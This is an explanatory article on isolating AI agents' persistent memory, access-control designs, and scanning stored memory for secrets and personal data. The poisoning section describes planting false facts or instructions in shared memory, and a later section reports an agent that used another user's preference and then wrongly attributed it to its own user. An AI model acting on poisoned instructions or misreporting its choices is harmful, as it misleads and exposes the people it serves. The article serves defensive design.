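# Keeping AI agents out of each other's memory, and scanning stored memory for personal data and secrets

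## What an agent's memory is and how it is read

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a booking system, and uses the result to choose its next step. Many agents now also have persistent memory, which is information the agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. For example, a coding agent keeps notes on how a project builds, and a personal assistant keeps its user's preferences, appointments and contacts. The memory store holds these records, and each record, whether a note, an extracted fact or a summary, is called a memory item.

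Memory stores collect personal data, passwords and access keys from what users tell agents and from the files, emails and web pages agents read. There are four main proposals for protecting these stores: refuse other agents access unless someone has explicitly granted it (default deny), let agents share memory under access rules, scan the store and remove sensitive items, or judge what may be disclosed each time an agent uses its memory. Each acts at a different stage as information moves into and out of the store.

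Persistent memory lasts between sessions, unlike the context window, which is the text that a model can take in during one call. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next. An agent without persistent memory starts each session with no record of earlier ones, so it is forgetful but also fairly easy to reason about. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that once records outlive the session, private material can leak to other users or sessions if nothing enforces its scope. An item's scope is the set of users, agents or sessions for which it may be read.

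### One fact through the loop

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into four stages that repeat until the agent has an answer. Take the example of Cam, an invented traveller in *Partition Memories by Entity*, by Mem0, which sells a memory service to people who build agents. Cam tells a trip-planning agent to avoid shellfish and, if possible, to choose boutique hotels.

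1. Retrieve. The agent takes Cam's message as input and looks in two places. Short-term memory is a sliding window over the current session. Long-term memory is a database that outlasts it, and on the first day it holds nothing about Cam.
2. Plan. The software around the model joins the standing instructions, the retrieved memories, the tool descriptions and the latest input into one text. The model answers with either a tool call or a final reply.
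3. Act. If the model chose a tool, the agent runs it, and the tool's response becomes the next input. Common agent frameworks typically allow 5 to 20 tool calls per user request.
4. Write. The agent appends the exchange to short-term memory and saves it to long-term memory, sometimes after summarising it. "Cam avoids shellfish" is now a memory item.

When Cam opens a new session two weeks later, the short-term window is empty. Cam asks for somewhere to eat near the hotel. The agent searches the database for the stored items closest to that request and adds them, including the shellfish item, to the text that the model reads. The model then searches for restaurants with "no shellfish" among the parameters, which sends the fact to a restaurant service even though Cam didn't repeat it.

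Many deployed systems do this retrieval automatically, out of the user's sight. A tool's response also works as a search key, so text from a restaurant's website can retrieve items from Cam's memory just as Cam's own words can. Lin and colleagues list several ways for items to enter memory: explicit instructions from the user, automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the agent's surroundings, and transfers from other agents. A password in a log file that a coding agent reads could therefore become a memory item even though nobody asked the agent to remember it.

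### Kinds of store

The simplest store is a folder of text files. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes one directory per code repository on the user's machine, with an index file named MEMORY.md and a separate file for each topic. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the model opens topic files as needed. Claude Code does not use search to rank the index entries. Most of the format's appeal is that anyone who can open the folder can read, correct or delete the notes. According to *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the main fault is that old decisions, debugging notes and guesses pile up next to current guidance until the file is hard to trust.

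A vector index is the usual choice for larger collections. It stores an embedding of each item, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *CALMem* (2026), which describes a memory layer for chat assistants, gives exact settings. Its software embeds the query with the same model it used for the stored items, and scores every item by cosine similarity:

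cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the query's embedding and d the item's. It drops everything that scores below 0.4 and returns the five highest. This is how "somewhere to eat" can find "avoids shellfish" although the two phrases have no word in common. The method is weaker on exact strings such as file names, version numbers and error codes, where AAIF recommends adding keyword search.

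Knowledge graphs store facts as entities joined by named relations. The *POLE+O Data Model* from Neo4j, which makes graph databases, uses the example sentence "I work at Acme Corp in San Francisco". Its relation types include "works at" and "located at", and it links each entity to the messages that mention it. Graphs suit facts that change, such as who manages a team now and who managed it last year. They also connect things a user said months apart, so a graph can reveal more about a person than any single message.

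The remaining common form is a running summary. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's current memory continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, while the older version kept an explicit list of saved items. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the opposite change in Claude, from a legacy design that rebuilt one synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours to a newer one that saves individual topics during the conversation. Like extracted facts and embeddings, a summary is a derived copy, something made from an original memory item. It loses detail, and a mistaken conclusion can remain in it after the evidence is gone. OpenAI also warns that the summary shown to the user does not necessarily include everything ChatGPT can draw on.

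### Relevance and permission

The cosine formula compares the query with a stored item and takes no account of who is asking. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit et al., 2026) likewise describes traditional vector retrieval as using similarity alone to decide which items are eligible. In Mem0's tutorial, the travel service at first keeps all its customers' memories in one bucket, and a recruiter's nut allergy turns up in another traveller's dinner reservation. The ranking worked as designed, because an allergy is highly relevant to a dinner booking.

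Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, measured how often this happens in a simulation of 10,000 conversation histories with several participants. When the software retrieved items by relevance alone, 82% of the contexts it assembled for the model contained at least one item that somebody present was not entitled to see. When it checked authorisation before ranking, none did. Liu's ranker compared words rather than embeddings, and the histories deliberately included similar facts about other participants, so the 82% reflects a hard test rather than everyday use. But both kinds of ranker lack information about who is entitled to see each item.

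The system can fix this by taking the top k from only the items whose scope includes the reader, rather than from all items. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between search speed and storage in large databases. With a single shared index, most of the search effort can go to vectors the reader isn't allowed to see, while a separate index for each role means storing another copy of a vector for every role that shares it.

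### Whose memory it is

A scope check needs labels to check against. Mem0 offers four.

| Identifier | What it labels | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| user_id | A person whose preferences persist across interactions | cam_traveler |
| agent_id | An agent with a distinct role | travel_agent |
| run_id | A temporary session, such as a support ticket | support_ticket_9234 |
| app_id | A product or a partner's deployment | enterprise_portal |

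By default, Cam's shellfish item does not carry both Cam's user_id and the trip planner's agent_id. According to the current version of Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory*, Mem0 attributes each extracted fact to whoever stated it. A fact stated by the user gets a user_id and an empty agent_id, while one stated by the assistant gets an agent_id and an empty user_id. Only run_id and app_id go on every record. A search by user_id alone does not filter on the other three fields, so it returns that user's items from every session and app.

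ChatGPT and Claude separate memory by a coarser label, the user's account. Gao and colleagues reviewed both products and Mem0, and found that all three providers tie each user's long-term memory to a unique identifier and enforce access when the system retrieves it. Within an account, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Both products can also separate memory by project. Claude gives every project its own memory, and ChatGPT has a project-only setting that prevents it from using outside chats within a project, or the project's chats outside it.

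### Three boundaries

Memory isolation means using access control to prevent others from reading an agent's or user's memory. It involves three separate boundaries, and a product can enforce one strictly while lacking the other two.

The boundary between users is the familiar one. It keeps Cam's items out of the recruiter's sessions, and account-level memory exists to draw it.

Products differ widely in how much memory they share between agents that serve the same user. Claude's chat and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud, which Anthropic presents as a convenience. Claude Code keeps the notes of a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) in a separate directory. Zep, which sells graph memory, says in its *FAQ* that context for one conversation comes from the user's whole graph, including their other conversations.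 In Mem0's tutorial, the travel service adds a chef agent, which searches by Cam's user_id alone and receives Cam's hotel preferences along with the food ones. The tutorial treats this as a leak and adds filters for the chef's own agent, app and session. When the chef then asks for "any food alerts", it gets back only a liking for Kyoto cuisine, and the shellfish warning is missing along with the hotel preference.

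When two companies rent the same service, one company's agents might read the other's data. Pinecone, which runs a vector database, describes three ways of keeping customers apart. Separate indexes divide the data physically and cost the most. Namespaces divide a single index logically and limit each query to one customer. Metadata filters keep all the data in one index and depend on each query including the right filter. Within an organisation, members' memories may still be accessible to administrators. On Claude's business plans, an owner cannot view a member's individual memories in the product, but administrators can export them.

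A setting can isolate users less than its name implies. Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads* cautions that its multi-tenant option requires a user identifier on certain writes but does not limit all reads to one user's memory. A read that doesn't check the identifier can therefore return another user's memory.

### Secrets, personal data and how to score a scanner

A secret is a value that grants access to something, such as a password, an API key (a string that lets one program use another's service), a token or a private key. Whether a string is a secret can depend on facts outside the text. For years Google told developers that the keys they used for services such as Maps were not secrets and could be included in a web page's public code. In February 2026, Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reported that the same keys also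 gave access to Google's Gemini AI service if somebody had enabled Gemini in the same project, which made them secrets even though their text had not changed. Leon's employer, the security firm Truffle Security, found 2,863 such live keys on public web pages. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026, and Google scheduled the end of support for all standard keys for September.

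Personal data, which American sources call personally identifiable information (PII), is information that identifies a person or that someone can link to one. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes both details that distinguish or trace an identity, such as a name or a social security number, and other information linkable to an individual, such as medical or employment records. An archived US government page, *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, adds that no single category of information determines what counts as PII and that each case needs its own assessment. For example, "Avoids shellfish" identifies nobody on its own, but storing it under Cam's user_id links it to a particular person, and it may reflect either a taste or a medical condition.

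Two measures describe how well a scanner, a program that searches stored text for such items, does its work. Recall is the share of truly sensitive items that it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a store holds 1,000 items, of which 20 are sensitive, and a scanner raises 30 alerts, of which 15 are correct. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/30, or 50%. Either measure can be misleading on its own, since a scanner that flagged all 1,000 items would have 100% recall but 2% precision, and one that raised a single correct alert would have 100% precision but 5% recall. Recall is harder to measure in practice because it requires a count of what the scanner missed, which is usually available only on test data that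 people have labelled by hand. A missed password stays in the store, where later sessions can retrieve it, while a false alarm may cause the deletion of an order number that the agent needed.

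## The case for denying other agents access by default

Default deny limits how many agents can read a password that a scanner has missed. Most of the argument for it comes from fail-safe defaults and least privilege, two of the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for multi-user computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, and in any large system somebody will give some files too little thought. If an administrator forgets to permit a legitimate request, the person who needed the file complains and the administrator corrects the rule. If the system instead allows access by default and an administrator forgets to forbid an improper request, the wrong person can read the file while everything keeps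 working, and perhaps nobody notices.

When an agent is wrongly allowed access, the error seems to go unnoticed. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 test scenarios with teams of agents and found that auditing only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the privacy violations. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) also points out that many benchmarks clear an agent's context between tasks, which erases the evidence that information crossed from one task to the next.

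The claim that people notice wrongful refusals is weaker for agents than it was for computer users in 1975. A person who can't open a file gets an error message, but an agent that lacks permission for an item may only get a shorter list of search results. Mem0's chef agent, for instance, got no sign that the shellfish warning was missing. People can therefore learn from refusals only if the memory system reports them. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends an alarm for attempts to retrieve memory across partitions.

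Least privilege means that every user and program gets only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs had the access that was misused.

### Counting read paths

Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each with its own store, and every agent can read every store. Each agent can read 19 stores besides its own, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 read paths. If the company instead denies access by default and makes 12 grants, each letting one agent read one other agent's store, there are 12 paths, about 3% as many. If one store contains a password, 19 other agents can read it under open access, compared with an average of 0.6 per store under the 12 grants.

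The gap widens as the company adds agents. With open access, n agents have n(n − 1) read paths, so the twenty-first agent adds 40, 20 in each direction, without anyone deciding to allow them. Under default deny, it adds none until someone grants access.

Information can reach agents that have no direct access to its source, because an agent that reads an item may write a summary of it into its own store. How far it can spread depends on how the grants are arranged, not just how many there are. If the 12 grants form a chain of 13 agents, each able to read the one before, a fact from the first agent's store could eventually reach the last. Counting these indirect routes, information could flow between 78 pairs of agents. If all 12 grants instead let one coordinating agent read 12 others, and nobody can read the coordinator's store, it could flow between only 12 pairs.

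In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues likewise say that the layout of connections between agents is fundamental in determining how much data leaks from their memory. They plant labelled personal data in one agent's memory, and an attacker then tries to extract it over several rounds of interaction.

### Private unless marked shared

Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, give default deny a compact form. They built it on AIOS, a framework that runs agents in roughly the way an operating system runs programs. Its kernel, the central layer beneath the agents, retrieves memory on their behalf. Every memory item m carries an owner, which is the agent that wrote it, and a sharing label. The kernel applies one rule to decide whether agent a may see the item:

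visible(m, a) = true if owner(m) = a or label(m) = "shared"; otherwise false

If the label is missing or malformed, the kernel treats the item as private. A programmer who misspells "shared" therefore only keeps a useful note from other agents. If items were shared by default, misspelling "private" would let other agents read a private note.

When an agent asks for memory while another agent is still writing, the kernel waits up to five seconds and then continues with whatever it has. Lum and Zhang accept an incomplete answer here because it only makes the response less personal, but they do not accept a similar compromise on visibility.

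Lum and Zhang's tests offer limited support for denying access by default. In 450 trials in which every item was private, no agent received another's memory, but these trials used a comparison setup without the kernel's management, so they are weak evidence for the kernel's own filter. In another 450 trials, with profile and task memories shared, the kernel retrieved 1,798 items, and none were conversation memories, which it keeps private by default. Lum and Zhang did not test mixed settings or agents trying to break in.

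The rule also depends on the kernel correctly identifying the user a request concerns. If a request carries no user identifier, the kernel tries the most recently registered session, then a list of identifiers it has seen before, and finally the agent's own identifier. Under a strict application of fail-safe defaults, the kernel would refuse the request instead of guessing. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that if the kernel picks the wrong user, it will still enforce the rule as designed, but on the wrong person's memory.

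Another drawback is that labeling an item "shared" gives every agent access to it. In a system with 20 agents, the label opens the item to the 19 others, and the rule provides no way to share it with only one of them.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, allows narrower grants of access. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* describes a gateway that evaluates each request before passing it to the memory store. The developer writes policies in Cedar, an open-source language, and each policy permits or forbids certain requests.

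| Policies that match the request | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| One or more that permit, none that forbid | Allowed |
| One or more that forbid, none that permit | Refused |
| Some that permit and some that forbid | Refused |

A typical policy permits a request only if its user identifier matches the one in the caller's signed login token. An agent with Cam's token therefore can't get the recruiter's memories by putting the recruiter's identifier in the request. A prohibition always overrides a permission, so a careless later grant can't cancel an earlier restriction. If a company forbids its agents to read payroll memory, and one team then permits its assistant to read everything, that assistant still can't read payroll memory.

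Mistakes in AgentCore policies tend to cause requests to be refused. For example, if a policy refers to a field that some requests don't contain, AWS accepts the policy without a warning, and the gateway then rejects those requests with an error code. This is irritating, but the developer discovers the mistake as soon as the agent stops working.

The protection has gaps. In a log-only mode, meant for testing, the gateway records the requests it would have refused but lets them through. The policies also cannot check individual records in a batch operation, which creates, updates or deletes many records at once. A developer can block or allow such operations only as a whole, using AWS's ordinary permissions.

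AWS advises developers to divide memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, and to allow access across those divisions only when someone grants an exception. Each agent's role limits which parts of the store it can reach, so the permission system refuses if the agent requests the wrong part by mistake. AWS warns against sharing by default but accepts sharing that someone has designed and authorised, such as a product knowledge base for all support agents. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) favours more sharing but sets a similar condition, describing sharing between users as safe only if private content never reaches a scope that other users can read.

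### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

In June 2026, Microsoft advised against putting everything in one store and instructing the model to ignore other agents' notes, though this may be simpler than enforcing separation. It recommended using deterministic systems, which give the same answer to the same request every time, to control memory access and isolation, and warned that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

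Because instructions and retrieved memories reach the model as one text, it can't reliably tell which parts are authoritative. A memory item copied from a web page may contain instructions. Even without an attacker, the model has to withhold a private item at every step, including each tool call, for as long as the item remains in its context, whereas an access check has to work only once, before the model reads anything.

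*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) supports Microsoft's position. It tested agents that serve many people in one organisation and found that even state-of-the-art models did not reliably restrict information to authorised users.

Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* recommends isolating memory by user, agent and tenant, using access control lists and limited-scope tokens, and giving a subagent only the memory it needs. Microsoft lists architectural complexity among the drawbacks, along with slower retrieval where the system also screens each item for safety. Code outside the model can also have bugs. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that one commercial service identified the requesting agent correctly but did not use that identity when fetching a record.

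A developer who accepts this advice still has to decide where in the retrieval process to put the check. *MemLeak* (2026), by Mudgal and colleagues, compared three places. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, the leak arose because the system searched a single pool of all users' items and returned some that belonged to another user. In experiments with synthetic users, any one of three controls could block that path: partitioning the store, filtering by an owner label, or checking ownership of the context the search returned. However, the controls are open to different mistakes.

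| Control | When it acts | A mistake that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioned store | Before the search | The software opens the wrong user's partition |
| Ownership filter | During the search | A programmer leaves the filter out of one query |
| Check on returned context | After the search, before the model reads the results | Some text reaches the model by a route without the check |

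Partitioning is the closest of the three to default deny, because a forgotten filter cannot expose what isn't in the partition. A check on the returned context is a good second layer because it can catch errors from either earlier stage. Used alone, it can make the agent less useful. If a search returns five items and four belong to other people, the check leaves the agent with one, even though the user's memory may contain several more that would have helped.

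*Authorization Before Context* (2026) argues for checking the assembled context at this late stage. It objects that most earlier tests look for leaks in what the model has already written, when it is too late to prevent them. Its evidence also comes from synthetic data.

Combining the three controls protects against an error in any one of them, but not against a wrong owner label or user identity, because all three rely on that information.

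### Contamination between honest users

Default deny can also prevent errors unrelated to privacy. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent applies one user's working assumptions to another user. In its opening example, three people ask a hospital database agent how many patients there were "last year". The first means the calendar year and correctly gets 0. The second explains that "last year" means the past 12 months and correctly gets 2. The agent saves that definition in shared memory, so when the third person asks the original question, it wrongly answers 2.

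Yang and colleagues tested two systems with shared memory, both running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about medical records. It saves each question with the code that answered it, and reuses these examples when later users ask similar questions. The researchers ran it on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, is a Slack workspace assistant that sees the whole history of everyone's conversations.

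The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, each reasonable for the user who stated it. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject, keeping only tasks the agent completed correctly without the convention in memory. They ran each pair three times. The contamination rate is the share of these runs in which the stored convention changed the result.

They sorted the conventions into three types. In semantic contamination, the agent reuses one user's meaning of an ambiguous term. For example, a Slack user agreed with the agent that #general was only for official announcements. When a later user asked it to post a survey in the most populous channel, the agent chose #random, which halved the survey's reach. In transformation contamination, the agent reuses a rule for processing data, such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number, when the next user needs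 exact figures. In procedural contamination, it reuses a way of working. One user approved of leaving out messages with links because they were usually automated, and the agent then left them out when another user wanted a ranking by total messages.

The overall rates were 60% on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack. Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, 59% were wrong answers.

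Yang and colleagues then tried cleaning the memory by having a language model rewrite each interaction before the system saved it. The model kept the facts and useful solution steps and removed personal preferences and local rules. If it couldn't separate them, the system saved nothing from that interaction. The table gives contamination rates before and after cleaning.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
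|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning nearly solved the problem on Slack, where the memory was ordinary conversation. Once the cleaner had removed the sentence that stated a convention, little remained for the agent to copy. EHRAgent's memory also contained code, which was only partly cleaned. The cleaner could delete the words "round the costs" but leave the rounding command in the program below. MIMIC-III has a more complicated structure than eICU, so the agent copied old code more often, along with more of the conventions left in it. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove from code because they shaped the whole program rather than a single line.

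Isolation would have stopped all of these errors, including those that survived cleaning, because the agent had already shown it could do each task without the other user's convention. This is an advantage over any method that has to recognise the problem in the text. But the researchers designed the encounters to be risky, with handmade conventions and closely related tasks, so the rates don't measure how often these errors happen in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't count the times another user's saved solution helped. Instead of isolation, Yang and colleagues suggest labelling items with their user, task and scope, checking them again before reuse, and having the agent write fresh code rather than copy the old.

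### How poisoned memory spreads

Attackers can deliberately use the same route through which honest users do this much damage by accident. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in memory so that they influence an agent later. AWS warns that one bad write to a shared pool becomes an input to every agent that reads from it. If 20 agents share a pool, a single poisoned item could reach all 20. Under default deny, it reaches only the agent that stored it and any others allowed to read that agent's memory.

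Lin and colleagues describe how poisoned content can spread from agent to agent through shared memory, from one person's memory into an organisation's, or from one session into later ones through a stored profile. Isolation obstructs the first two routes but not the third, because an agent still reads its own store in later sessions. Microsoft adds that the harm may appear days later in an unrelated conversation, when the user is less alert and the original source is hard to trace. Tracing is easier when there are few read paths.

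To prevent poisoning, default deny has to cover writing as well as reading, because an agent that can write to another's store can poison it without being able to read it. AWS also suggests attaching a cryptographic signature to sensitive items and checking it whenever an agent reads them. The signature shows whether an item has changed since it was saved, but a false item from an authorised agent will pass the check. Lum and Zhang's visibility rule has the same limit, since an agent with permission to share can share something untrue.

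A private memory store also does not stop outside content from reaching an agent. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), poisoned content spread among assistants with entirely private memories because their users exchanged documents.

### When all the agents serve one person

The most natural objection is that agents working for the same person don't need to be kept out of each other's memory. That person is already entitled to see everything, and separation makes the agents worse at their job, as the chef agent's missing shellfish warning illustrates.

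*My Financial Agent Knew My Kid's Rocket League Rank* describes a useful test of this objection. Echo, the AI agent that wrote it, handles publicity for Mike Zupper, a software engineer who ran ten agents on one computer using the agent platform OpenClaw. During a routine audit in early March 2026, Zupper found that the finance agent's memory contained a family member's breakfast calories, a school timetable and a child's rank in a video game.

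The cause was a memory plugin that kept every agent's items in one table. The table stored each item's text, embedding, importance, category and time, but not which agent it came from. After each conversation, the plugin extracted facts and saved them to the table. Before each response, it searched the whole table and added the closest matches to the agent's context. In a backup from before the fix, 16 of the 17 items came from the family member's personal assistant.

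OpenClaw let Zupper deny individual agents the use of memory tools, but the plugin saved and retrieved items automatically, without going through those tools. An agent with no memory tools therefore still received the other agents' memories. The plugin also kept collecting for two days after Zupper thought it was off. By then the table held 56 items, including business decisions and references to login credentials.

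This account covers one household and comes from one of the agents involved. The bug report was still open when Echo published the account. OpenClaw's documentation refers to separate stores for each agent and warns that a different memory plugin can bring back information that a user told an agent to forget. Still, the missing column is a concrete design fault, and it undermines the objection in two ways.

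First, the agents had one operator, but the information was about several people. The family member had told a personal assistant about school and meals, but had not chosen to tell Zupper's publicity agent. Second, agents that serve the same person can face very different risks. A publicity agent writes for the public, and a research agent reads web pages that strangers control. Either is more likely to leak a private fact than an agent that only plans meals.

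A leak can happen even when only one user is involved. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* gives the example of a coding agent that sees administrator credentials while debugging and later includes them in production code. The user may be the same throughout, but many more people can now read the credentials.

Some experimental evidence also favours dividing up a single user's memory. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested seven leading models with the same stored memories arranged in different ways. Sorting the memories into fixed subject areas reduced leakage between unrelated topics in six models, and subject areas that adapted to the content helped all seven. The experiment changed how memories were arranged for the model but did not restrict access to them, so it supports separation by subject more directly than separation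 by agent.

Separation does have the drawback raised in the objection, and Zupper's eventual design allowed for it. Each agent now searches only its own files, and a separate service holds shared pools on subjects such as health, finance and projects. The published settings cover seven agents and six shared pools, and Zupper granted read access for 22 of the 42 possible pairings. The finance agent can read the finance pool and a pool of general context. The research agent can read three pools but write to none, so nothing it picks up from the web can go straight into shared memory. The chef agent can read the family and health pools, where a warning about shellfish would belong.

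## The case for sharing memory under access rules

Zupper added shared pools because agents with separate stores must each learn everything for themselves. Suppose 20 employees each have an assistant, and one assistant has worked out, after several failed attempts, how to file a claim on the company's expenses site. If nothing is shared, the other 19 may repeat the same failures. Supporters of shared memory argue that access rules should apply to parts of a store rather than the whole, because the same store can hold both instructions for the expenses site, which could help anyone, and the bank details of the employee who made the claim.

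In *INMS*, Gao and Zhang (2024) proposed an early form of shared memory, a common pool of agents' conversations with no access controls. They argued that isolated agents miss the exchange of knowledge that people get from talking to each other. Later designs aim to keep that benefit while limiting who can read what.

### What agents gain from each other's experience

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of sharing memory in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They used a system called ShareMem, which shares experiences between users' agents but keeps each user's preferences separate. An experience is a procedure for a type of task, with a note of which preferences to look up, and a preference is a particular user's choice. For example, an experience might tell the agent to check how the user likes a drink served before ordering it, while the preference is "extra ice".

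1. A language model extracts experiences from a user's past tasks and adds them to that user's own collection. Its instructions tell it to replace specific values, such as names, addresses and prices, with blank slots.
2. The model uses the changes it made there to update the shared pool, where it can add, replace or remove experiences.
3. When a new task arrives, the software selects up to five experiences from the user's own collection and the shared pool together, favouring those from the same website or type of service.
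4. The software retrieves up to ten of the user's own preferences, and the agent can search for more as it works. The software fixes the user's identity for these searches, so the agent can't ask for anyone else's.

The researchers used three benchmarks to compare ShareMem with the same system restricted to each user's own memory. Mind2Web tests whether an agent chooses the right action on recorded web pages, and VitaBench 2.0 covers delivery, in-store and travel services. MemoryCode checks whether code follows the instructions a user gave in earlier sessions. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with shared experiences.

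| Model | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1 → 47.2 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 66.4 → 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 25.0 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7 → 43.1 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 → 47.6 | 21.9 → 23.1 | 68.1 → 69.0 |

Sharing memory helped every model on every benchmark, though usually by only one to four points. A user's own preferences helped far more. On VitaBench, Qwen completed 7% of tasks with no long-term memory and 27% with the user's preferences alone, so an agent with a completely private store would get most of the benefit.

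The Mind2Web test also favoured sharing, because no user's agent had any experience of the websites it was tested on. Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3 when the researchers reassigned the training examples so that about half the tasks had relevant experience in the user's own memory, and it disappeared when nearly all of them did. Sharing therefore seems most useful for new users and unfamiliar tasks.

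The benefit of sharing also depends on the quality of what agents share. Most of the Mind2Web experiences came from human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced these demonstrations with recordings of agents' own attempts, including their mistakes, ShareMem's lead over private memory shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Sharing still helped on VitaBench, where agents started with no experiences and learned only from tasks they had completed successfully.

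### When an agent follows someone else's preferences

Hu and colleagues tested a more permissive version that also retrieved other users' preferences. It reserved at least seven of the ten places for the current user, labelled every preference with its source, and told the agent to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. On VitaBench and MemoryCode, it scored below ShareMem on average with every model. Gemma's MemoryCode score dropped from 57.6 to 50.1.

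Some agents ignored the labels. One agent ordered a hot milk tea for a user whose memory specified extra ice, because another user had once ordered it hot. It then attributed the choice to the user it was serving. Another agent booked a business-class flight to Seoul for someone who needed economy, because a different traveller preferred business class. A coding agent named a function "fn_gcd_chx" because another user wanted "chx" in every function name, although its own user wanted names to end in "_y".

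The researchers looked for such cases among failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. They confirmed misuse in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, about 3.4% in each. The rate reached 10.7% for Gemma on MemoryCode. The researchers counted a case only if a language model confirmed it three times in a row. They did not measure how many cases the initial screening missed, so the true rates could be higher.

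These results suggest that keeping preferences out of the agent's reach works better than telling it not to use them. They also suggest that sharing the procedure but looking up the convention each time could reduce the contamination in *No Attacker Needed*, where agents copied one user's conventions into another's work. But ShareMem still relies on a model to remove private values before sharing an experience, and its benchmarks measure task success, not how often a private value survives this step. *XferAgent* (2026), which also improved agents' performance by sharing experience, removes sensitive details first and acknowledges that this provides no formal privacy guarantee.

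### A permission graph

A system can restrict who may read each item instead of relying on a model to clean everything it shares. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this by attaching a permanent record of provenance to every memory item. The record includes the user and agents that contributed to the item, when they did so, and which resources they consulted, such as databases or APIs.

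The system also keeps a permission graph, which records which users may use which agents and which agents may use which resources. These permissions can change over time. When agent a serves user u at time t, the agent may read a shared item m only if both conditions hold:

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to the item, and A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may currently use. R(m) is the set of resources the item draws on, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the serving agent may currently use. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set.

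Suppose a finance agent uses a sales forecast to answer an analyst's question and stores the answer as a shared item. If a strategy director later asks the same agent a similar question, the agent can reuse the answer, because the director is allowed to use the agent and the agent is allowed to use the forecast. A market researcher who isn't allowed to use the finance agent can't get the answer through any other agent either. If the company later withdraws the finance agent's access to the forecast, the agent also loses access to the stored answer, because the rule applies current permissions at every read.

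The rule has a weakness when the information comes from a conversation. If Cam tells a trip planner, "I don't eat shellfish", the agent consults no resource, so R(m) is empty and the second condition always holds. Anyone else allowed to use the trip planner also meets the first condition. To protect the fact, the system must store it in a private tier that only Cam can read, or remove the sensitive part before sharing it. In the experiments, a language model redacted, anonymised or paraphrased items as the system stored them, so privacy depended partly on the model's judgement as well as on the strict rule for reading.

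The clearest measured benefit of sharing is fewer lookups. In a test with five users and questions about 609 news articles, sharing reduced calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61% compared with isolated memory, while accuracy stayed about the same. The largest reduction came when half of the users' questions overlapped. Every user could use every agent, so the test provides little evidence about access control.

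In another test, four business roles had different permissions and sharing memory still saved calls, but the test had no correct answers, so accuracy could not be measured. In a test where permissions changed over time, users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at each stage. All three tests used benchmark or synthetic questions and simulated groups of users. Rezazadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models in their system could occasionally breach its policies.

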